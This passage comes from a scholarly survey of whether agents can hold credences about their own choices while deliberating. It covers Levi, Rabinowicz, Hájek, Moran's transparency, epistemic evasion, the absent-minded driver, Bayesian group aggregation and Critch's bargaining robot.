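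Rabinowicz assumes that she is radically uncertain about q and should take every value from 0 to 1 seriously. He then applies a rule that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982, which rates an option by its lowest expected utility over all those values. Refusing the commitment is worth 0. The lowest expected utility of accepting it is the smaller of PS − C and C − PS. Each is the negative of the other, so the smaller one is below 0 unless both are 0. She should therefore accept only if C = PS, that is, if the price divided by the prize equals her credence.

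The method works only if she is radically uncertain about which side she would have to take. If she thought the two sides equally likely, q would be 1/2 and the commitment would be worth 0 at every price. She would have no reason to refuse a price of 1 or 9, so we could learn nothing about her credence from her answers. If she thought it even slightly more likely that she would have to buy, she would have a new reason to order red. With q at 0.6, for example, the commitment would raise the value of red by 2 relative to white. Rabinowicz admits that people are seldom so uncertain, and that this is not a promising way to measure anyone's credences. He wanted to show only that act credences can have some connection to betting.

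The rule that makes the price informative may also keep the commitment from being neutral. Suppose the diner accepts at a price of 7 and chooses her wine before she knows whether she will be the buyer or the seller. If she orders red, she gains 3 as a buyer or loses 3 as a seller. If she orders white, she loses 7 as a buyer or gains 7 as a seller. If she applies Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule to the wines as well, the lowest value of red falls by 3 and that of white by 7. In the earlier example, where white was worth 10 to her and red 6, this makes her indifferent between them. A smaller prize reduces the effect. With a prize of 1, the difference between the wines changes by only 0.4, but that could still decide a close choice.

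The result also depends on a disputed rule. Levi's own rule for such cases first keeps every option that has the highest expected utility for some value of q, and then picks the one with the least bad worst outcome. Accepting at a price of 7 passes the first stage, but the diner could lose 7 if she has to buy and then orders white, whereas refusing costs nothing. As Rabinowicz notes, under Levi's rule she should therefore refuse even at the price that matches her credence.

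### Whether a screen is needed

Screening the forecast from the choosing module is worthwhile only if that module is better off without it. Rabinowicz had replied to Spohn that a useless credence does no harm. If so, the screen is unnecessary.

The 0.7 does no harm when the diner is choosing wine, since her expected utilities don't depend on it. A forecast can do harm in the version of Pruss's two-box case where a perfect predictor has put either $100 in A or $200 in B. There, a causal decision-maker whose record suggested A took A and got $100. If a screen hides both the record and the probability that the money is in A, the choosing part knows only that it will find $100 if it takes A and $200 if it takes B, so it takes B. An evidential decision-maker would take B with or without the screen, because evidential theory doesn't use the act credence. The screen therefore helps only a choosing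 part that would otherwise let the forecast influence its decision.

Rabinowicz also thought that act credences could save effort, by letting the diner skip unattractive wines that she is unlikely to order. But it is not clear that an act credence should guide her. She may be unlikely to order a bottle because she wouldn't like it, or only because she never considers it. Erik Carlson, whom Rabinowicz cites on a related point, observed that someone can believe she won't do something, because she won't deliberate about it, and still believe that she would do it if she gave it serious thought. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the diner will consider a certain Riesling and a 60% chance that she will order it if she does. Her act credence is 1.2%, assuming that she won't order it without considering it, but the 60% seems a better guide to whether the bottle is worth considering. The 60% is a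 conditional credence, which she can keep under the strong thesis.

Rabinowicz also finds a use for act credences in the kind of feedback Skyrms described, which a complete screen would stop. Spohn's reply that decision theory is not a theory of how people deliberate also applies here. Rabinowicz does not consider any of his three answers decisive alone, but he thinks together they give good reason to doubt the strong thesis.

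More recently, Hieronymi has argued against the screen, denying that predicting and deciding require separate points of view. Suppose a close friend, whose judgement you trust, is confident you will adopt a certain child. You now expect to adopt, but you haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as your friend thinks you will. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to put the prediction out of your mind, and your growing conviction only confirms how well your friend knows you.

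Her example challenges even the weak thesis, since you could be certain of the outcome while you are still deciding. Hieronymi separates being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. If you have a 30% chance of developing a disease whatever you do, the outcome is uncertain but you have nothing to decide. The adoption may be certain, but it still depends on your decision, so it would be unreasonable to wait for it to happen by itself. On this account, the diner can keep her 0.7 in mind as long as she remembers that it is a prediction of what she will order, not a decision about what to order.

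The case is easiest to accept because the prediction and the reasons agree. When they conflict, Hieronymi thinks a person has to plan around the prediction, resist it, or settle for the next-best result. A screen wouldn't help with planning, since the choosing part would lack the forecast it had to plan around. It might help someone who has finished planning and only needs to resist, such as the marathon runner on a wet morning, if thinking about her record would discourage her. That would be a practical reason to hide a forecast from some people, but it wouldn't show that nobody can choose unless the forecast is hidden.

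### Levi's reply of 2007

Levi replied to Rabinowicz in a collection of papers for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday. The reply does not discuss the credence module, the forgotten bet or the betting commitment. But Levi concedes that a deliberating person may have act credences if she doesn't use them to calculate expected utilities, which comes close to the modular reading. The diner's credence of 0.7 could meet this condition if a screen kept it from the module that chooses.

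The two philosophers disagree more about what the thesis would change. Rabinowicz thought that most of decision theory and game theory could get by without act credences. Levi thinks that giving them up would be a serious matter for both evidential and causal decision theory, and uses Newcomb's problem to show why. Suppose that when the predictor expects people to take one box, 90% of them do, and that when he expects them to take both, 90% of them do. To evaluate taking one box, you need the reverse probability, that he expected it given that you do it. If m is your credence that he predicted one box, this is

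0.9m / [0.9m + 0.1(1 − m)],

which is 0.9 if m is 0.5 but only about 0.08 if m is 0.01. You therefore need to know m. But m also fixes your credence that you will take one box, at 0.1 + 0.8m. If act credences have no place in deliberation, m has none either, and you can't evaluate your options. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, and that it gives causal decision theory no real case in which to disagree with its rivals.

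The argument works when you know the predictor's reliability in that form. If you know instead that 90% of people who took one box found the million, you already have the probability you need, and m can stay hidden. So the modular reading doesn't remove every version of Newcomb's problem. It leaves a choosing part that can use only the probabilities of outcomes given acts, and Levi says that expected utility theory of this kind survives his thesis.

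Robert Aumann's 1987 argument about how rational players will behave in games needs shared probabilities over the players' moves. Levi expects to lose these probabilities, and Rabinowicz could find no replacement for them. The modular reading might save them, since each player's predicting part, if there is one, could hold them. Each choosing part would still need enough information to pick its move, so this is at most the beginning of a repair.

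A deeper disagreement is about what credences are for. On the modular reading, a person has a purely cognitive capacity to estimate how likely something is, whether or not she has any use for the estimate. Levi, a pragmatist in the tradition of John Dewey, rejects this. He holds that probability judgements serve to determine expected values, in both theoretical inquiry and practical deliberation. He accepts that other ways of measuring how strongly someone believes something, such as the economist G. L. S. Shackle's, may serve other purposes, but he holds that a probability that never contributes to an expected value has lost its function. By this standard, a credence module could keep the diner's 0.7 only if some inquiry or decision used it.

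Hájek uses Levi's own pragmatism to question the claim that credences vanish during deliberation. Levi thinks that a change of opinion is justified if it is at least as good as the alternatives for the purposes of the inquiry. The diner supposedly gives up her credence when she starts deliberating and gets a new one when she has decided, and Hájek asks how either change could meet that standard. Levi's argument from betting suggests an answer for the first change. If she kept the credence and bet by it, white or red would no longer be an option, so she gives it up to keep both options open. But this reason applies to the part of her that chooses, not to a part that only predicts, which has no options to keep open.

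## Whether a predictor and a chooser together make one agent (from 2016)

If deliberating makes the diner drop her credence of 0.7 that she will order red, she has no credence about it until she decides. Hájek calls this a credence gap. He objects that the strong thesis puts a gap into every ordinary decision. He doesn't object to gaps as such, since he has spent years using exotic mathematical examples to criticise textbook definitions in probability theory.

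Losing a credence without new evidence violates the standard Bayesian rule for changing one's mind. It also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that your credence now should equal the credence you expect, on average, to have later. Even Levi allows the diner a credence of 0.7 about red wine this morning, when she expects to be deliberating at seven o'clock. But if she will have no credence about red wine then, she has no later credences to average.

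In another of Hájek's cases, which is harder to explain away, someone has plenty of evidence about what an agent will choose and then discovers that she is the agent. Suppose the waiter describes an unnamed regular who orders red seven times in ten and is choosing now. The diner gives red a credence of 0.7, then realises that he means her. Hájek finds it odd that her credence should vanish then. The problem also arises if she is unsure who she is. Suppose there are two regulars, her credences that they will order red are 0.7 and 0.2, and she thinks she is equally likely to be either. Averaging gives a credence of 0.45 that she herself will order red. To avoid having a credence about her own choice, she would have to give up a credence about a stranger.

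Liu and Price answer that gaps are commonplace, because changing one's mind takes time. A satellite navigation system has no current route while it recalculates, and an old-fashioned airport arrivals board shows no times while its flaps are turning. If their Miss Marple knows before lunch that she will spend the afternoon between opinions, she violates Reflection too. They think that once the diner discovers she is the regular, she has a new way to find out what the regular will order, because she can decide what to order herself.

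These replies show that a gap is not absurd in itself, but they don't show that the diner has one. Hájek gives the example of someone choosing between jobs at two universities when one raises its offer by $10,000. It is natural to say that she is now more likely to take that job, though she is still deliberating. He also thinks that credences mainly serve to represent uncertainty, whether or not a choice depends on them, and a deliberating person is uncertain what she will do. Game theorists also use act credences, for instance when they assume that every player knows the small probability that each player, including herself, will slip.

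### The man and his phone

Dividing the agent into parts fills the gap, because one part can supply a credence that another lacks. In Liu and Price's model of the man with Siri on his phone, the pair uses the man's own credence where he has one and Siri's estimate from his records where he doesn't. If he gives beef a credence of 0.6 and Siri gives his ordering red wine a probability of 0.7, the pair has both credences.

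Liu and Price conclude that the strong thesis is true of some models of an agent and false of others, so anyone who asserts it of agents in general has to say what an agent is. The predictor and chooser together also violate Joyce's evidential autonomy, since Siri, the predictor, fits its estimates to exactly the evidence that Joyce lets a deliberating person ignore. Liu and Price take this result more seriously because they think that evidential autonomy plausibly marks an important boundary and that the strong thesis does not.

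A defender of either principle can reply that the man and his phone together are not an agent. Perhaps they form an extended mind, and only the man's part of it is an agent. The phone's location can't matter much, because Rabinowicz's credence module would have the same function inside the man's head. Liu and Price suggest that authority makes the difference, and illustrate this with tennis. When a player challenges a call, the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye takes a few seconds to rule on whether the ball was in. Someone could meanwhile ask Siri what Hawk-Eye will show, but the answer would be only a prediction, and Hawk-Eye's ruling would override it. If the rules let Siri's answer stand, Siri would be part of the umpiring system, and its answer would be a ruling instead of a prediction.

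An arrivals board, unlike the umpire, would simply become a better board if its makers added a screen that shows the latest times while the flaps turn. A person is like the board in that she stores information, and a phone can fill her gaps. But when she decides what to do, she is like the umpire, and forecasting her decision is not part of making it.

Authority over the choice is too strict a test of what belongs to a person, though. The diner's estimate that the kitchen is serving beef has no authority over her order either, yet it is plainly hers. A better test may be who is responsible for the estimate. We can criticise the diner for a careless belief about the menu, and Professor Procrastinate for accepting a review without considering his record. If Siri misjudges the man's habits, the fault is mostly in the software. By this test, a predicting part in the head belongs to the agent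 more clearly than a phone does.

Organisations are a more familiar case. Hájek points out that we treat groups as agents that deliberate and have credences, and he finds the strong thesis especially implausible for them. A company's lawyers might put the chance that its board will approve a merger at 70% while the board is still debating it. The company is responsible for both the estimate and the decision. A defender of the thesis could reply that the 70% is only the lawyers' credence until the board adopts it.

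### Transparency

Liu and Price trace what is right in the strong thesis to a feature of self-knowledge that philosophers call transparency, relying on Richard Moran's account in his 2001 book *Authority and Estrangement*. If you ask someone whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she searches her memory. But if you ask whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window, and so answers a question about her own mind by considering the weather.

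Moran extends this to action. When a person asks herself what she is going to do now, she considers what would be good or feasible, and she knows the answer once she has decided. He calls this route to self-knowledge deliberative and contrasts it with a theoretical route, which starts from evidence and ends in a true description of oneself. The waiter can know the diner's order only by the theoretical route. The diner can use that route too when she thinks about next month, but while she is choosing tonight's wine, the deliberative route replaces it.

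The two routes can lead to the same words, but the waiter's forecast leaves the choice open, while her answer makes it. If he says "she'll have the red" and she orders white, he was wrong about her. If she says "I'll have the red" and then orders white, she has changed her mind, and she need not have misread any evidence.

Moran adds that nobody could rely on the theoretical route alone. Someone who treated everything in her mind as data would have no beliefs or intentions for the data to be about. A divided agent therefore can't consist only of predicting parts, because there would be no choice for them to predict.

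The guest at the bed and breakfast may have a simpler reason for being unable to say whether he expects to order toast today. He may be unable to think about two questions at once, his expectation may be changing too fast to report, or his decision may leave nothing to predict. Liu and Price illustrate the first explanation with two imaginary creatures that choose at random. One tosses a small internal coin and can have a credence of 0.5 in heads while the coin is in the air. The other has to unplug its whole processor and toss that, so it has no opinions until the processor is back in place. If people are like the second creature, the gap in their credences is an accident of how they are built, and a phone could fill it. Moran's explanation would hold however much attention the guest had to spare, because asking him whether he expects to order toast just repeats the proprietor's question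 about whether he will have it.

Hájek discusses a similar idea, that deciding and predicting are like seeing the duck and the rabbit in the well-known ambiguous drawing, which nobody can see both ways at once. He replies that a person can have a credence without attending to it. Liu and Price accept this. On their view, transparency excludes only a credence that she forms by studying evidence about herself while she is making up her mind. They therefore regard much of the dispute as verbal, and the disagreement comes down to three words:

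| Word | The strong thesis holds if it means | The strong thesis fails if it means |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | an evidence-based estimate that she relies on now | any estimate on record, including one from before she began to deliberate |
| Deliberation | a single step in making up her mind | a process of many steps, with a partial intention after each |
| Agent | whatever takes responsibility for the choice | a person together with her phone |

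This diagnosis fits the argument about wine well, since the diner's order doesn't depend on how we use these words. The marathon runner's problem is more than verbal, because she would still have to decide what to do with her 30% figure even if she and the bookmaker agreed on every definition. Vavova suggests that the runner could either have a lower credence that she will fail than her record indicates, because the outcome is up to her, or accept the figure from her record but be less sure of it than she would be of the odds in a lottery. The first option breaks the usual rule that credences should match known chances.

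### The charge of evasion

The choice of words also matters morally, because dividing oneself into parts can sound like an excuse. White imagines a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that he ought to save it, but says he is only making the prediction that anyone who knows him would make. He seems to be speculating about something that is his to decide, and saying that one part of him was merely reporting on another would hardly excuse him.

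Marušić calls this "epistemic evasion" in a definition that White quotes. We are guilty of it when something is up to us and we settle whether we will do it by looking at evidence about ourselves instead of the reasons for and against. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, develop the charge with the example of a marathon runner who has an 80% chance of winning a place in the lottery and an 80% chance of running if she wins one. She can decide to run provided that she wins a place and isn't injured, but not provided that she still feels like it on the day, because then she would not yet have decided to run. Unlike an injury, mere reluctance would not give her a reason to drop out.

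They argue that if she treats the second 80% as a forecast, she is committed to saying both that she will run and that there is a 20% chance she won't. They think she should instead treat the evidence as a sign of difficulty, ask whether the race is worth the effort, and prepare for the moment when her nerve fails, perhaps by joining a training group or watching *Chariots of Fire* the week before. But they concede that the evidence can prevent her from knowing that she will run. They compare her to someone who has done a long calculation correctly but doesn't know that the answer is right, because she has good reason to think that she often makes mistakes.

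It is hard to see how the runner could plan for the difficulty without making a forecast. Suppose that running the race is worth $1,000 to her. She has a 50% chance of managing it if she trains alone, 80% if she joins a group for $100, and 85% if she pays $400 for the group and a personal trainer. After costs, the three plans are worth $500, $700 and $450, so she should join the group without the trainer. Marušić and Schwenkler describe a choice like this one and object that the calculation consists of predictions about something that is up to her. But without these percentages, or something like them, she can't tell whether the trainer is worth the money.

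If a runner is divided into a part that predicts and a part that chooses, the first could make the 80% estimate and the second could make the decision. That would explain how she can think both "I will" and "I may not", but a friend who has offered to meet her at the finishing line still needs a single answer from her.

### Planning for one's own failures

White rejects the charge in this general form. Suppose you would like to phone your mother on Mother's Day, but your calls tend to end with you saying something cruel. If you predict that this one will too, you admit that a decision you make now to be kind may not last once she asks about your love life, without denying that you will choose your words and be responsible for them. White thinks you may reasonably send an email instead. If a kind call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −20, you should phone only if the chance of cruelty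 is below 20%.

Similar arithmetic would excuse behaviour that White condemns. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has told him one, and since he expects to let it out eventually, he tells it now, when it will get a laugh. Suppose keeping the secret for good is worth 10, telling it now is worth 2, letting it out later is worth 0, and Pierre has a 10% chance of keeping it. Staying quiet is then worth only 1, so by this calculation he should tell.

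White blocks this conclusion with an "anti-opportunism constraint". If Pierre could trust himself, loyalty would outweigh the laugh, so he may not use his untrustworthiness as grounds for counting the laugh in favour of telling. With the laugh excluded, telling now is worth 0 and he should stay quiet. The email satisfies the constraint because your reason for sending it, to spare your mother's feelings, is also a reason for a kind call.

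The constraint may not be enough. In one example, Patty is giving up smoking but keeps an almost full packet, because she will probably relapse and would then save $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with giving up, so the constraint permits this, but she doesn't seem to be taking her attempt seriously. White considers a further rule that people should give less weight to the costs of failure when an act would help them succeed, such as throwing the packet away. He is unsure we need this rule, since even a slightly better chance of giving up may be worth more than $10.

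White's defence concerns later choices. He agrees with Spohn and Levi that the probability of your present choice is no reason for or against it. If you treated the high probability that you will stay in bed as a reason to get up, deciding to get up would remove that reason. His defence therefore helps an agent made of successive selves more than one whose parts exist at the same time. An agent with simultaneous parts can have a forecast of her present choice without evasion, but she would be evading if she offered it as her reason for the choice.

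### Whether the division is a defect

Hieronymi rejects the idea that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints. She traces it to Kant, who hoped to reconcile human freedom with science by placing the rational will beyond the reach of scientific methods. In her view, we need only distinguish two questions, each with its own kind of reason. A player may expect to lose a match because her opponent is better, or she may decide to lose it. Either way, she thinks she will lose. Evidence supports her expectation, and whatever she hopes to gain by losing supports her decision. She can also do both, throwing the match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength.

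In a more fanciful case, you pay neuroscientists to use a chip in your brain to make sure you decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning you decide to stay on the couch, though you're still confident you will change your mind. At 7:30 you think "eh, fine" and go. You still had to decide, because the prediction alone would not have got you off the couch, but you didn't have to forget the prediction first.

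Until 7:30 this is a prediction about a later choice, and even Levi allowed those. The case counts against him only if your confidence lasts through the moment of decision, and Hieronymi sees no reason to think it would lapse then. Her adoption example avoids this difficulty because in it you are already working towards the decision your friend has predicted.

Hieronymi limits the charge of bad faith to two kinds of pretence, both taken from Sartre. One person pretends that a prediction has settled the matter and left him nothing to decide. Another, a gambler, treats his resolution to stop as if he need do nothing more to keep it. A different version of Pierre does neither. He expects to let the secret out later, when it would do his friend great harm, so he tells it now, when it will do little. He plans around a bad choice he expects to make, but he admits that the choice is his.

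She also doubts Marušić's proposal that evidence of weakness should count only as evidence of difficulty. Writing the review might be the least troublesome option for Professor Procrastinate if he could rely on himself to do it. His problem is that he can't, and he needs a prediction to know that.

Hieronymi thinks that when all is well, a person can settle now what she will do later, without extra incentives or precautions. If she has to plan around a later decision, it is as though she were leaving it to someone else. Hieronymi calls this disunity a familiar defect of agency, an ordinary kind of weakness of will. On this view, the bargaining selves in Ainslie's theory show what happens when self-government fails, and are a poor model of how it normally works. Better forecasting would not fix this defect. The professor may be right that he won't write the review, and a phone with his records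 could make the same prediction, but his January and June selves would act as one agent only if his decision in January were enough to get the review written.

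## Whether the parts add up to a coherent whole (1979 to the present)

An agent can lose money when parts of her that exist at the same time disagree about how likely she is to do something. Suppose the diner's predicting part has a credence of 0.70 that she will order red. It sells a stranger a bet for 70 cents that pays $1 if she orders red. Her choosing part has almost settled on red, so it has a credence of 0.95 and buys an identical bet from the stranger for 95 cents. If she orders red, the two $1 payouts cancel, and if she orders white, neither bet pays. She is 25 cents poorer either way, although each part traded at a price it considered fair.

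Selling low and buying high can be rational. An investor may sell a share in the morning and, after good news, buy it back for more in the evening. Two friends who disagree may lose 25 cents between them without either being irrational. The diner's loss counts against her because she has both credences at once and pays for both bets herself.

Whether a screen between the parts exposes the diner to this loss depends on what it hides. Rabinowicz's screen hides the forecast from the choosing part, but it need not hide the choosing part's leanings from the predicting part. If the predicting part can see those leanings, it will raise its credence as the diner settles on red, and it will stop selling at 70 cents. If the screen works in both directions, both prices stand, and the stranger can repeat the trade for as long as the diner has money.

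She could also prevent the loss by letting only one part bet, or by having the parts look for the best price before dealing with strangers. The choosing part would rather pay the predicting part 80 cents than pay the stranger 95, and the predicting part would rather receive 80 cents than 70. The money would then stay with the diner, though one part would end up richer than the other. Some later models use such gains and losses to decide how much influence each part has. All these arrangements avoid a sure loss by giving the whole agent a single betting rate at any one time, whether or not that rate is accurate.

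### The absent-minded driver

Parts that want the same thing can also interfere with each other. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. Home is off the second exit of the highway, and getting there is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the two exits apart, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

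If he can't choose at random, his best plan is never to exit, which gets him to the motel. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so he expects exiting to be worth 2 on average. He now wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew that he would reach a junction.

Chance improves the plan but doesn't remove the conflict. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his average payoff is

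4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. A driver who follows this plan on many nights reaches the second junction twice for every three visits to the first. At any junction, he should therefore have a credence of 3/5 that it is the first. Suppose he now reconsiders, and picks a new p for this junction and any later one while holding that credence fixed. The value of his choice appears to be

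3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

because from the second junction he gets 1 if he continues and 4 if he exits. This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But if he really drives this way he will average only 1 per trip, no more than if he had never exited.

His odds of being at the first junction would change as well. Someone who continues only a third of the time is at the first junction on three visits out of four, and with those odds p = 1/2 looks best. The adjustments converge to a fixed point at p = 4/9, where the odds and the choice are consistent. That choice is still worse than the plan he made in the bar.

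Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. On their view, the driver can decide only what to do at the junction where he is. What he does at the other one is something for him to predict. If he predicts that he will follow the plan there, his options are worth

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6  
Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

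Since the two are equally good, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

| What the driver thinks he is choosing | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Both junctions, at fixed odds of 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Both junctions, at odds that fit the choice | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| This junction only | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Piccione and Rubinstein prove a general version of the last result. In any problem of this kind, no self can improve on the best plan by changing only its own act while taking the other selves' behaviour as given. But selves who reason this way can also settle on a bad plan. Suppose that the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The best plan is never to exit. However, if the driver expects to exit at the other junction, he must be at the first, and continuing would only take him to the exit worth 0. So he exits and gets 1, and neither self can do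 better by changing its own act alone.

Aumann and his colleagues answer that the driver can coordinate his selves only before he sets out. Piccione and Rubinstein, replying to critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), call this assumption plausible but see no compelling reason to accept it. They ask why the driver should believe that changing his mind at one junction is no evidence of what he does at the other, when he faces exactly the same considerations at both. His two selves are like the twins in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and an evidential decision theorist would expect them to change their minds together.

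Treating the driver's selves as fully separate agents can also give him abilities he doesn't have. Itzhak Gilboa modelled him as two agents, each equally likely to reach a junction first. If both must behave alike, they continue with probability 2/3, as in the driver's best plan. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the one who continues comes first, and they get home. Their average payoff is 2, more than any plan can give the driver. The agents can do this because each knows which one he is, whereas the driver at a junction does not.

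The agreement between plan and act also depends on how the driver calculates his credence that he is at the first junction. He gets 3/5 by giving each visit to a junction equal weight. If he instead gives each trip equal weight and divides that weight equally among the junctions he reaches, he gets 2/3. Continuing is then worth 1.67 and exiting 1.33, so he would depart from the plan even if he chose only for this junction.

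Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on which method is right, but they give an example in which counting by trips loses money. A fair coin decides whether the road has one junction or two, and the driver always continues. At each junction, someone offers him a bet that pays him $1.10 if the road has one junction and costs him $1 if it has two. Counting by trips, he thinks the two roads are equally likely and accepts. If he accepts every time, he wins $1.10 on half his trips and loses $2 on the other half, an average loss of 45 cents per trip. The self at each junction takes a bet that looks favourable to it, but the man bears the combined loss. Counting by visits, he gives the one-junction road a credence of 1/3 and declines.

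Wei Dai, in a 2009 blog post that is also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver doesn't simply remember or recompute the best plan at each junction and carry it out. A reader of the post identified what goes wrong if he instead maximises his expected payoff as it looks from a junction, letting the odds vary with p. That quantity is

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p),

and it is highest at about p = 0.53. The top line is just twice the value of the plan in the bar, since it counts a trip once at each junction. The bottom line is the average number of junctions he reaches, so the formula favours plans that reach fewer of them. Without that division, the best choice is 2/3 again.

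Piccione and Rubinstein themselves say that sticking to the best plan is obviously the right rule. Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, also finds that the driver's evaluation of his plan changes along the way without giving him a real reason to drop it. But this agreement may not extend to every kind of forgetfulness. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, constructs a case with a different pattern of information, in which a driver who reconsiders the best plan one act at a time would depart from it.

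### Different aims and different credences

Unlike the driver's selves, Ainslie's bargaining interests don't share one set of payoffs, and parts with different aims may also disagree about the facts. The whole agent would be coherent if we could combine the parts' credences into one set and their utilities into another, and the agent then used both to maximise expected utility.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, studied this procedure for groups of people. They required the group's credences to depend only on the members' credences, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. They also required the group to adopt any credence that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another (Pareto optimality). They proved that only a dictatorial procedure for beliefs meets all these conditions, so one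 member's credences have to serve as the group's.

Philippe Mongin proved a related result in 1995, which *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) summarises. When the members' beliefs differ, a group that maximises expected utility cannot respect every preference they all share unless one member dictates.

Dietrich illustrates the conflict with two gentlemen considering a duel. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. The first badly wants to avoid losing, while the second doesn't mind losing. The second will win if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

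| | Utility if the first wins | Utility if the second wins | Credence: first is stronger | Credence: second is stronger | Credence: second is better armed | Value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 1 | −5 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |

Both want to fight, but an agent with their average utilities and average credences would refuse. The refusal seems reasonable, since the gentlemen agree only because each is confident that he will win, and at least one of them is wrong. Mongin called such agreement spurious and doubted that a group has to respect it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore proposed in 2004 that a group has to follow a shared preference only when its members agree on the probabilities involved. A group meets that requirement by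 averaging both credences and utilities.

Averaging credences has its own drawback when the group learns something. Suppose the gentlemen learn that the second does not have a better weapon. If the group updates its own credences, its credence that the first is stronger becomes 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. If the gentlemen update first and the group then averages their new credences, it becomes 0.72. A bookmaker can exploit this difference. He sells the group a bet for 83 cents that pays $1 if the first gentleman is stronger, with a refund if the second has a better weapon. He also sells it a bet for 6 cents that pays 10 cents if the second does not have a better weapon. If the second does not have one, the bookmaker buys back the first bet for 72 cents, so the group loses 11 cents on that bet and gains 4 on the other, a net loss of 7 cents. If the second does have one, the group gets its refund but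 loses the 6 cents it paid for the other bet.

Dietrich shows how to avoid this. The group should still average utilities in the ordinary way, but it should combine credences by multiplying them, taking a root and rescaling so that they add up to 1. The result is then the same whether the members update before or after the group combines their views. Dietrich proves that, if there are three or more possible states of the world and the group meets a very weak requirement to respect shared preferences, only rules of this type let it both maximise expected utility and learn as a Bayesian would.

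The impossibility results are less of a problem than they seem for an agent with one part that predicts and one that chooses. If only the predicting part has credences and only the choosing part has aims, the predicting part is a dictator about beliefs, but there are no other credences for it to override. The diner lost 25 cents because her choosing part also had a credence. The theorems matter more for interests like Ainslie's, each of which has its own aims and may have its own credences.

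### A bargain that rewards the better predictor

Parts with different aims and credences might do better by bargaining than by averaging. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what agreement two people should reach when building a machine to act for both of them, and looks for policies that are Pareto optimal for them.

In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and none 0. They disagree about what colour the cake will look to the robot's sensors, which has no bearing on its value. Alice is 90% sure that it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is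 a bet on the colour with the cake as the stake.

A robot that gives fixed weights to their utilities can't follow it. With equal weights, for instance, halving the cake always scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15. Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must use each person's own credences to evaluate that person's utility, and must change the weights as evidence comes in:

new weight = starting weight × the probability the person gave to what the robot observed.

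If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5. Halving it scores only 10, so the robot gives it all to Alice.

This doesn't contradict Mongin, because the robot has no single credence about the colour that it applies to both people's interests. It behaves like an agent who is unsure whether Alice is right about the world and her utility is the one to maximise, or Bob is right and his is. Critch calls this link between facts and values a fiction, though he suggests that someone who bargains internally this way might feel that she was discovering the answer to a moral question.

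Suppose the diner has one interest that cares about her health and another that cares about pleasure. The first expects a headache after red wine with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.2. They could agree that a headache will multiply the odds in favour of the health interest by four, and that a clear head will divide them by four. Each would think this a good deal. But the agreement has to be binding, since the loser would want to cancel it the next morning. Critch assumes that the parties choose the whole policy in advance, which Ainslie's successive interests cannot do.

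It is also harder to reward a part for predicting what the agent itself will do. In Critch's theorem, the weights change only with the observations, and each person's probability for an observation is conditional on the acts the machine has taken. Both people know the policy, so they give the same probability to each act, and the acts can't shift the weights toward either of them.

If the weights did depend on forecasts of the agent's own acts, a part could gain weight by getting its way. Suppose one part of the diner wants red and is 90% sure that she will order it, and another wants white and is 90% sure of white. They start with equal weights, and a coin toss settles the first order in favour of red. The odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of the first part, which can then choose red for the second order and raise the odds to 81 to 1. Its forecasts look excellent from then on, but its weight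 reflects its control over her orders, since it knew no more about the coin than the other part did.

Critch's model draws a clear line between the machine and its environment. He calls this separation highly inappropriate if others can copy or simulate the machine, since the machine may then face problems like Newcomb's. At the time, he knew of no comparable theorem for an agent that is part of its own environment.

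### A committee whose members can veto

If bargaining goes well, the parts may stop behaving like separate parts. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, has argued both sides of this question. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he considers someone who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, but won't trade either of those for the other. An indifferent person would swap for a small bonus, but she wouldn't. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent.

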